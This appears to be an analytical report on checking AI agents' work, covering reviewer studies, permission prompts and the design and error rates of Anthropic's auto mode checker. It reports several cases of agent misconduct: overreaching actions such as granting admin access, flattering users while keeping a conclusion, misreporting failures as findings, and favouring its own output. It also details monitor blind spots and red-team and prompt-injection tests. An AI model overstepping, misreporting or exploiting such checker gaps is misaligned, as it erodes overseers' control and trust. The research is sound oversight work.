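New packages on public registries offer another clue about whether review is the bottleneck, because authors can publish there without a reviewer's approval. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found that after coding agents arrived in February 2025, growth in new packages rose to 23% on PyPI, the main registry for the Python language, and to 123% on crates.io, its equivalent for Rust. The difference suggests that review isn't the only limit, since one might otherwise expect large increases on both. The number of useful packages a language already has may also matter. The data can't show whether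 agents caused the growth or how much of the new software works.

Limits other than human review are easier to see outside programming. Dominguez reports that at Anthropic, code changes per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level and contracts per legal employee reached 3.1 times. Deals per salesperson reached only 1.7 times and hires per recruiter 1.4 times. Faster review by salespeople or recruiters would do little to change this, because customers still have to decide whether to buy and candidates still have to attend interviews.

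### A flood of vulnerability reports

Organisations that accept work from strangers can't control how much arrives. Many software projects run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. Before language models, a convincing report took hours of skilled work, so most people who sent one had probably found a real flaw. AI made it possible to produce a plausible report in minutes, but a maintainer still had to read the code to check whether the flaw existed.

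curl, a program for transferring data that is built into a vast number of devices, is the best-known case. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of a small security team for half an hour or more each. Stenberg later said that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from above 15% to below 5%. At three people and half an hour each, a report costs 1.5 hours of work. The team would therefore have spent about 10 hours for each real flaw at the earlier rate and 30 at the later one.

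curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. This attacked the arrival rate, the one part of the queue formula that maintainers could influence quickly. It also had a price, because some honest researchers need the money.

In the spring, Stenberg described fewer junk reports and many more good ones, which people had also found with AI and which took hours of the day to handle. In March 2026 the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme that pays for flaws found in widely used open-source software, stopped taking new submissions because people were finding flaws faster than the projects could fix them. Node.js, a popular system for running web software, then paused its own bounty, which depended on the programme's money.

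Large numbers of junk reports and large numbers of correct reports need different remedies. To limit junk reports, a project can require a working demonstration of the flaw, which shifts the work of checking back to the reporter. When the reports are correct, the project has too few people to make all the repairs, and even a perfect automated checker would only confirm that every report in the queue needs attention.

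A company that runs its own agents has an advantage over curl because it pays for both producing the work and checking it. It can limit how many changes an agent may have awaiting review. People who can send reports to someone else's project for free don't have the same reason to limit how many they send.

### Does checking become the scarce input?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating each task with the cost of having people verify the result. The cost of automation falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verification falls slowly at best, because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, agents can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check, and growth comes to depend on what they call "human verification bandwidth".

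Their model sorts tasks into four groups:

| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A short program with good tests would belong in the safe industrial zone. Catalini and colleagues think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because a user can judge the result in seconds. An agent that makes thousands of small purchasing decisions over a year would fall in the runaway risk zone, because the quality of those decisions becomes clear only much later.

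Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use agents in the runaway risk zone anyway, because a company that skips the checks keeps the savings while much of the harm from hidden errors falls on others. Careful companies are then at a competitive disadvantage. This is the problem of losses to outsiders on a larger scale, so Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make companies pay for such losses. They also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink as companies automate the junior jobs in which people learn. Anthropic's junior hiring has fallen as its use of agents has grown.

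AI can also reduce the human effort needed for checking by summarising a long change, writing tests for it and flagging the parts that look risky. The automated checker in Anthropic's experiment stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and needed no human time. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review spread to most changes within months, and the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

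Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the checker may share the agent's blind spots. This is a fair concern when both rely on similar models and information. But tests that run a program, or a bank record that shows whether £60 left the account, don't depend on an AI model's judgement. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks where no such evidence exists.

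There is also some evidence that AI review still leaves reviewers with plenty to do. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but 89% also checked whether the AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, a task that didn't exist before. The results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the problem of having too many pull requests. It may still help, since the interviews suggested that teams turn to AI review because they are already struggling with too many.

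Human review can become the bottleneck even as each check gets cheaper. Suppose a job costs $80 to produce and $20 to check. Agents cut the production cost to $2, and better tools cut the checking cost to $8. Checking is now 60% cheaper, but its share of the total cost has risen from 20% to 80%. If the company still spends $100, it can complete ten jobs instead of one, but its spending on checking rises from $20 to $80.

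Whether human review becomes the bottleneck depends on whether the cost of doing the work or the cost of checking it falls faster, and on how much more work people order when the total cost drops. Catalini and colleagues derive a gap between the two costs from a model that assumes verification costs depend on human limits, so the model can't show whether software will make them less dependent. The answer probably differs by task. The cost of checking should fall quickly for code with thorough tests, but much more slowly for decisions to reject job applicants, because an employer may never find out that a rejection was wrong.

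### Checking before, during and after the run

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that when a company stops approving every action an agent takes, the work of checking moves to other points. Before the run, somebody has to decide what the agent may do and which actions need confirmation. During the run, the system has to record enough for someone to notice a problem and step in. Afterwards, somebody has to validate the result and repair any damage, and people need a way to challenge the result.

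Setting rules beforehand can save a lot of time, because one rule covers many cases. A worker who reviews 400 refunds at five minutes each needs about 33 hours. Suppose the shop instead spends three hours writing rules and testing them on old cases. The software then holds 20 unusual refunds for the worker, which take 1 hour 40 minutes to review, and the worker later checks a random 50 of the others, which takes 4 hours 10 minutes. The total is just under nine hours.

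The drawback is that nobody reviews the other 330 refunds. If 1% of them are wrong and each mistake costs $200, the shop loses about $660. A reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes would have prevented about $530 of that loss. The 24.5 hours saved are worth $735 at $30 an hour, so the new arrangement leaves the shop about $205 better off. An error in the rules that affected all 330 refunds would leave it much worse off, unless the sample exposed the error while the shop could still recover the money.

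Moving the work usually changes people's jobs too. Interviewees for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which covered 58 companies that use Claude, said its most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. A support worker who used to approve refunds may now write rules and investigate samples, which takes different skills and is harder to fit between other tasks.

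Shi and DiFranzo describe two risks when people check an agent's results instead of approving each action. A short summary can hide the step where things went wrong. The agent also supplies the explanation and the validation, so a person who checks the result may be reading only the agent's assessment of its own work. Shi and DiFranzo recommend checkpoints before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when the agent is very uncertain, and when an action affects people other than the user. They don't recommend a return to constant approval, because it causes fatigue.

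Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public research papers, technical documents and other sources to see which of these mechanisms outsiders could clearly identify. Control over the agent's tools was clear in 40 sources and monitoring in 37. The placement of checkpoints was clear in only 6, the independence of whoever or whatever validated the work in 4, recovery from mistakes in 2, and a way to challenge an action in 1. These counts don't show how common the controls are, because they chose sources rich in technical detail and a company may have controls that it doesn't publish.

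If the counts do reflect what developers build, much of the checking has moved to the stage where it is hardest. When an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may not know that an agent made the decision, and may have no reference number for it. The support worker who receives the complaint has to reconstruct what happened from the trace, if the shop lets support staff see it.

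## What should reviewers be shown, and when should they be asked?

Many people don't read an agent's trace closely, though it seems the natural thing to show a reviewer. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what an agent may do, 42.1% of survey respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

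In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a better display would help. They ran three studies at Microsoft Research on Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code while its user watches. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

### What people missed in the trace

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could edit its plans, watch its browser or take over. They checked its work as much or as little as they chose. The final results were wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

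The mistakes were easy to overlook. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it. The cart held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. The flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. The citation view explained the answer in text that linked to screenshots. The specification view listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, along with the assumptions the agent had made.

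| View | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time on a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

Participants using the specification view did best and took longest on wrong results. However, 65% and 39% are only 15 and 9 judgements out of 23, and each view came with different tasks, so the specification view may have had easier ones. The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. Several people who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because a sequence of steps can look sensible even when one of them went wrong.

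### A faster interface that caught no more errors

In the third study, the researchers linked the specification view to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement showed the corresponding screenshot. Twelve new participants judged some results with this interface and others with the standard one.

The study reports its findings as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples:

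g = (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)) × (difference in averages) / (standard deviation)

Participants who correctly spotted a wrong result took 270.8 seconds on average with the standard interface and 229.6 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and N, the total number of results compared, was 26, so g = 0.97 × (−41.2 / 61.7), or about −0.65. If times follow a bell curve, the average person using the new interface was faster than about 74% of those using the standard one.

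| What changed with the new interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by people who found the error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all results | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence of people who missed the error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

These intervals are very wide: the first runs from a large gain in speed to a slight loss, and the second from a moderate fall in accuracy to a large rise. "Barely changed" therefore describes only this sample, and a larger study could still find a useful improvement. The intervals may even be too narrow, because each participant supplied several judgements. The largest of many reported effects is also likely to be an overestimate.

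Participants judged 35 of 48 results correctly with the standard interface and 37 of 48 with the new one. The reported figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the gain came from marking two fewer correct results as wrong.

Misplaced confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, plausibly because the new interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, even when the trace was wrong.

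A study of twelve people can show that a problem exists and suggest why, but it can't show how common the problem is. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Few people would do that at work.

### Are plans reviewed more carefully than prompts?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that fewer, larger decisions get more attention. A plan arrives once, before the user has answered dozens of prompts, and users can judge it because they know what they wanted.

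But the same gap could arise without any extra attention. Suppose a plan contains n separate choices, and the user objects to each one 3% of the time, as with single actions. If one objection is enough to reject the plan, the user would reject 1 − 0.97ⁿ of plans, which reaches 39% when n is about 16. A plan for a substantial programming task could easily contain 16 choices.

Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent has not started on the task. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a revision. To compare attention directly, researchers would have to put the same mistake into plans and single prompts and see where people catch it more often.

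*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence that asking less often is not enough. In the experiment, 113 people outside the software industry supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the ten actions a model had flagged, which included all seven overreaching ones. The third wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

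| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Saw what a model flagged | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Wrote standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who answered fewer prompts did not answer them more carefully. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. Perhaps people take a prompt triggered by their own rule as proof that the system is under control.

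The result has limits, partly because some of the overreach was harmless or even welcome. Nearly everyone, for example, approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited extra participants for the third group alone, so the groups were not fully randomised. The experiment is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts alone make reviewers more attentive, but it doesn't test larger decisions, because every prompt still concerned a single action.

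### How often to interrupt

Checking only at the end can waste work, because later steps may build on an early mistake. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, gets each one right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from an error by itself. With one check at the end, an average of 2.4 steps must be redone. A second check after step five cuts this to 1.4. The extra check therefore saves time if it takes less time than redoing one step and searching for the mistake.

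In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a fuller version of this calculation. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants usually checked the final result and, if it looked wrong, searched the history from the beginning, told the agent what to fix, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers' model estimates how long each stage takes and places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time.

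In a test with 48 people, checkpoints during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The tasks were simulated and contained errors copied from real agents. The model also assumes that people will recognise a wrong result when they look at it, which the Magentic-UI participants often didn't. It is therefore useful for saving time, but not for predicting how many mistakes people will catch. As agents improve, the same calculation will give fewer checkpoints.

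### Recording one's own view first

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers sometimes record their own decision before they see the agent's. For a refund, the worker would read the customer's message, look at the photograph and enter an amount before the screen showed the agent's proposal. The agent's figure can't influence the worker's first judgement, and the shop gets a record of how often the two disagree.

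*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants. Making people think before accepting an AI answer reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. Explanations alone did not reduce overreliance. The most effective ways of making people think were also the least popular, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

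The main drawback of this method is time, since the worker has to do most of the job again. Jarmak also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless answers. The method suits a decision with a short answer, such as an amount, much better than a change to 60 files, because few reviewers could write their own version of such a change first. A quicker alternative is to ask a question that requires looking at the evidence. "How much has the shop already refunded on this order?" is harder to answer by reflex than "Have you reviewed this?"

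### Grouping related actions

An agent can also draft a complete piece of work and present it as one change, with the old and new states side by side. The reviewer would then see duplicate refunds on one order together, rather than in separate prompts that hide the duplication. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts and dry runs wherever a task permits them, because an agent can revise a draft without undoing anything.

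Larger groups take longer to read, and one bad item can delay the good ones unless the reviewer can reject it separately. A reviewer can treat three refunds to one customer as a single decision, but must still judge 50 unrelated refunds from the past hour one by one. Some actions can't wait in draft because the agent needs their result before it can take the next step.

### Stopping before an irreversible step

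A hard stop is a point where software blocks an action until a person decides whether to allow it. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of instruction files for agents, distinguishes checkpoints enforced by the surrounding software from those that exist only as instructions. The freeze in the Replit incident was only an instruction.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two commercial designs. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for approval or hand control to a person, who can change the details before the action runs. Users seem to want to be able to make such changes, as several Magentic-UI participants asked for a way to propose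 an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting.

Hard stops leave the agent idle, so they make sense only where a mistake would be hard to undo. They can also fail without anyone noticing. Jarmak built an approval queue and later found that some scripts skipped it when a component was missing, while the queue still appeared to be protecting the system. An operator can test for this in a safe environment by rejecting an action, or disconnecting part of the approval system, and checking that nothing runs. The approval must also apply to the exact action the person saw, so that an agent can't get approval for £60 and then pay £600.

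### Evidence from outside the agent

In the pizza order, the mistake was visible in the cart but not in the agent's log. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in their preliminary study, where an agent's activity list gave 4 July as the date it had selected for a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A reviewer should therefore see the state of the cart, calendar or bank account, taken directly from the system that holds it.

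The main drawback is the engineering work needed to connect the review screen to each source and keep the connections working. Independent evidence can also be incomplete or false. A payment record shows whether £60 left the account, but not whether the kettle was broken, and a dishonest customer can send an old photograph.

A reviewer who lacks such evidence may ask the agent to justify itself. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study that shows why this is a weak check. Researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Many of the employees questioned its suggestions. GPT-4 first responded with more statistics supporting its conclusion. When people pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to try harder, but kept the same conclusion.

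Downes objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. Both objections are fair, since newer models may behave differently and it is not a fault for a model to defend a sound recommendation.

Even so, an agent's defence of its answer is useful evidence only if it defends wrong answers less often than right ones. Suppose 10% of an agent's answers are wrong, and that when challenged it defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. After hearing a defence, the reviewer should still put the chance that the answer is wrong at about 9.5%. The conversation has taken several minutes and barely changed that chance, though the reviewer may feel much more confident. Challenging an agent that gives way whenever someone objects is no more informative. Walsh advises checking facts outside the chat, which for a refund means opening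 the order.

### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can decide for itself when to consult a person. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. When Claude classified these stops by reason, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval before acting.

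Asking more often on harder tasks is desirable, but it doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. An agent that had the same probability of asking at every step would also ask more often on longer tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong points. To test an agent's timing, someone would need to identify the steps where a question was needed and count how many the agent missed, just as one measures a reviewer's catch rate.

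*SEAM* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It gave agents computer tasks in which one step would do harm, and separately asked the same models whether to stop or proceed when shown the same view. Across five model configurations, agents took the harmful step in 16% to 68% of the tasks where the model had answered "stop", compared with 75% to 95% where it had answered "proceed". The models' judgement was therefore of some use, but it often didn't prevent the harmful step during a task. This suggests that an agent's own questions can supplement a hard stop but can't replace it.

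Questions are most useful for preferences that the user didn't think to mention. Magentic-UI assumed that the family visiting the aquarium lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed. Participants liked being asked about such things, especially if the agent asked all its questions at once. Asking about every assumption would interrupt users too often, so the agent can put the less important ones in a short list beside the result.

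### One refund request, redesigned

Suppose the refund agent wants to pay £60 for the broken kettle, and the shop has already refunded £60 on the same order. An ordinary permission prompt might read "Send £60 to the customer's card?", with buttons for yes and no. A worker could approve it in two seconds and never learn of the first refund. A better request would look like this:

| Part of the request | What the worker sees | Where it comes from |
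|---|---|---|
| Question | How much should the shop refund now, if anything? | Fixed wording |
| Reason for asking | Second refund claim on this order | A rule in the shop's software |
| Order | One kettle, £60 | Order database |
| Refunds so far | £60, paid on Tuesday | Payment system |
| Claim | The full message and photograph | Customer |
| Policy | One full refund per damaged item | Policy document |
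| Assumption | "The first refund did not arrive" | Agent, marked as unconfirmed |

The worker enters an amount before the screen shows the agent's proposal of £60. If the two differ, the worker can keep their own figure, accept the agent's, ask the customer a question or pass the case to a colleague. The software holds the payment, the email and the update to the customer's record as one change until the worker decides. If nobody answers, the software does not send the payment. If the agent later changes the amount or the card, it must get a new decision.

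Reviewing this request might take three minutes instead of two seconds, so the shop should use it only for refunds that break a rule, such as a second claim or an amount above the price paid. The shop can send ordinary refunds without a prompt and check a sample afterwards. No experiment has tested this exact design, and the Magentic-UI results suggest that a clearer screen may mainly make people feel more confident. Before using the design, the shop should try it on old cases with known answers, then reject a test refund to check that the payment stops.

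## Which checks can be handed to software?

A shop that sends ordinary refunds without human approval relies on software to decide which refunds are ordinary. The table lists several ways software can make such decisions, roughly in order of how much each can guarantee.

| Check | What it can guarantee | What a person must still check |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access and undo | The agent can't reach certain systems, or someone can reverse its changes | Whether the limits are in the right place and the undo works |
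| Fixed rules | No action that breaks the rule goes through | Whether the rule suits the case |
| Formal proof | A statement is true in every case its assumptions cover | Whether it is the right statement |
| Tests | The program gave the expected results in the cases tried | Whether the tests match the task |
| Judgement by another AI model | Nothing, though it may catch most mistakes | How often it is wrong, and about what |

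A stronger guarantee can make an agent less useful. Blocking an agent's access to the payment system guarantees that it won't send a wrong refund, but also stops it from sending correct ones.

### Limits and rules

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer or the internet. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

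Version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, makes an agent's edits reversible. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces permission prompts with automated checks, relies on this. It lets the agent edit files inside the user's project unchecked, since the user can review the changes later. But someone has to notice that a file is wrong before they can restore it.

Software can check fixed rules, which give the same answer every time. For example, "Never refund more than the price of the order" only requires comparing two numbers, so the payment software can enforce it whatever the agent does. *Automation and Validation*, a blog post on checking AI output, recommends simple consistency checks, such as whether the money going into a transaction equals the money coming out. Every correct result passes such a check, but a wrong one can pass too, such as a £60 refund for a kettle that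 was never broken.

Rules can also block the right action. If the shop charged a customer twice for a £60 kettle and the customer returns it, the shop owes £120 on a £60 order, and someone has to be able to make an exception.

A rule guarantees less when a model has to interpret its terms. Anthropic designed auto mode's checker never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", even if the user asks. One example is sending secrets to an outside service, but the checker can apply that rule only if it recognises that a file contains a secret.

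### Proofs

In a formal proof, the author writes a statement in a precise language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks every step. Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software, but AI models can now write many of them. Nobody has to trust the model, because the proof assistant rejects a faulty proof. The proof assistant could have a bug, but according to *Automation and Validation*, it is far more likely that people will prove the wrong statement.

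Its author came across an example while doing work for Amazon's drone programme. Developers had formally verified collision-avoidance software, but the guarantee covered only objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, and aircraft that predictable would not need the software.

The online shop could make a similar mistake. Suppose it proves that its software never refunds more than the price of an order, however many requests arrive. A customer who paid £40 by card and £20 with a voucher could still receive £60 on the card, because the proved statement doesn't cover vouchers. Someone who knows how the shop takes payment has to read the statement and its assumptions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

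Some results are easy to check without a formal proof. If an agent reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, a program can confirm it with one multiplication, regardless of how the agent found the answer. Few decisions about refunds or job applicants can be checked this easily.

### Tests that reject correct work

Most software has tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on a chosen example and compares the result with the expected one, so a faulty test can reject correct work or let mistakes through.

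SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, shows how hard it is to write good tests. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix without seeing the tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that 93 developers helped select the problems, with three checking each one for a clear description and suitable tests.

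OpenAI, which released the set in 2024, later audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of these problems (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 26, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other 7 had various faults. The tests for one problem required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so many valid fixes failed.

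The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because problems with faulty tests are the kind that a good model keeps failing. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, 16% of the set would be flawed, more than the 5–10% Epoch AI had previously estimated. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too.

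Both audits are better evidence about false alarms than about missed mistakes. A false alarm from a test can still do damage, since an agent may rewrite correct code until it satisfies the test. The audits also suggest that a company should look for bad tests among the problems that a capable model keeps failing. OpenAI started there and found these flaws, which three reviewers per problem had overlooked.

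Passing a test can also be misleading. OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. In one case, the tests required a detail that the problem description left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that nobody should publish leaderboard scores without an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of the benchmark. A company that lets agents merge code whenever the tests pass could keep the same records for its own tests.

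### How auto mode decides

An AI model can judge matters that no rule or test covers, such as whether a command goes beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode uses a model for this, but only after simpler checks have let many actions through. In March 2026 Anthropic described the process as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would allow almost any program to run.
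2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead.
3. A quick filter examines everything else, including most shell commands and web requests. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, a slower check looks at the same information and reasons through it before deciding.
5. If the slower check also objects, the software blocks the action and gives the agent the reason. The agent then looks for a safer approach.
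6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision returns to the person. If nobody is there to ask, the session ends.

Auto mode also checks the instructions that an agent gives to a helper agent. The helper receives them as though they came from the user, so a step the user never requested might look authorised in a later check of the helper alone.

### Why the checker doesn't see the agent's reasons

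The filter and the slower check see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or what its tools returned. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent that is about to overstep may have written a persuasive justification, for instance that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes the tools' output because it could contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate program scans that output before the agent reads it.

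The checker needs the user's messages to know what the user authorised. In one case Anthropic reports, a user asked for read-only access to billing records and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. Comparing the request with the action was enough to reveal the problem.

Anthropic also tested giving the checker different information. The checker did worse on real cases of overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the tools' output. With only the actions, it missed the fewest such cases but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

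Because this information is hidden, the checker can't determine whether an agent that cancels a job by its number looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic has since given the checker some facts directly from the user's system, such as whether code is going to a public or private destination.

### How often the checker was wrong

In March Anthropic published error rates for the quick filter alone and for the two stages together.

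| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the filter alone would block about 9 of them and roughly 850 safe ones. The two stages together would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. Adding the slower check means about 810 fewer safe actions are blocked for each extra dangerous one let through.

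A company with a fragile production system might prefer the stricter filter, because a false alarm usually only makes the agent retry. But at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 safe actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. The stricter filter would soon bring back the permission prompts that people answer badly.

The 17% is much less certain than the other figures from the two-stage system, because it corresponds to only about nine misses in 52 actions. A true miss rate q is consistent with that result, at the usual 95% level, if the observed rate of 17.3% lies within 1.96 standard errors of q. The limits of the range are the two solutions of

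(0.173 − q)² = 1.96² × q × (1 − q) / 52

which are about 9% and 30%. The checker could therefore be missing as few as one in eleven overreaching actions or nearly one in three.

The range doesn't account for how Anthropic chose the 52 actions, which came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the checker might do worse on it.

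Counting blocks can't replace measuring these rates. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the checker is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 safe actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, so all of Gusto's blocks could have been false alarms.

### Flagged sessions and outside tests

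Anthropic's August comparison of real sessions found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, they could differ even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of them with serious harm. If the safety systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%.

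Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether something like this happened, because Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode. The bias could also run the other way and hide some of auto mode's advantage. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The gap appeared at every level of severity, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't remove the selection problem. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because people and the checker judged the same commands.

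Two outside groups tested auto mode with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, it caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across all the attacks, misses fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic points out that these attacks were much more malicious than Claude's ordinary behaviour, so 7% isn't an estimate of misses in normal use.

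In a test that Anthropic commissioned, the other group, Trajectory Labs, planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This was weak evidence for the checker, since the average success rate against Claude was only 0.09% even without it. The test was more informative about OpenAI's Codex, where turning on a similar checker reduced the success rate from 19% to 6%.

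### When the checker shares the author's mistakes

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes giving AI models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

A second model that read only the write-up would have had little reason to doubt this finding. Even with the raw data, it might have made the same mistake if it had the same misconception. A simple program that counted empty answers could have exposed the problem.

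An AI reviewer may also favour work like its own. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models preferred their own output to better human work when Epoch AI repeated the exercise. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models favoured their own answers, and those of related models, even after researchers allowed for differences in quality.

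Models may rate their own writing highly because it is familiar to them, or because they favour a certain style and so both write in it and reward it. If style is the cause, a reviewer model from another company that also learned to favour this style may have the same bias.

How a company presents the work to the reviewer matters too. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judged an action to be more correct or less risky when the conversation implied they had taken it themselves. A companion post of the same name adds that the effect was strongest when the model had actually taken the action. A company can reduce this risk by sending the work to the reviewer in a new conversation, as though it came from someone else. This doesn't help if the reviewer misunderstands the task in the same way as the agent that did the work.

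Shared mistakes also limit what a second reviewer can add. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, half of which come from a misunderstanding that its AI reviewer shares. If the reviewer catches 80% of the other mistakes but only 20% of the shared ones, it catches 50 in total. A second copy of the same model might catch 8 of the 10 other mistakes that remain but no more of the shared ones, raising the total to 58. A different check, such as a test, a bank record or a person who knows the subject, would raise the total to 90 if it caught 80% of all mistakes independently of the first reviewer.

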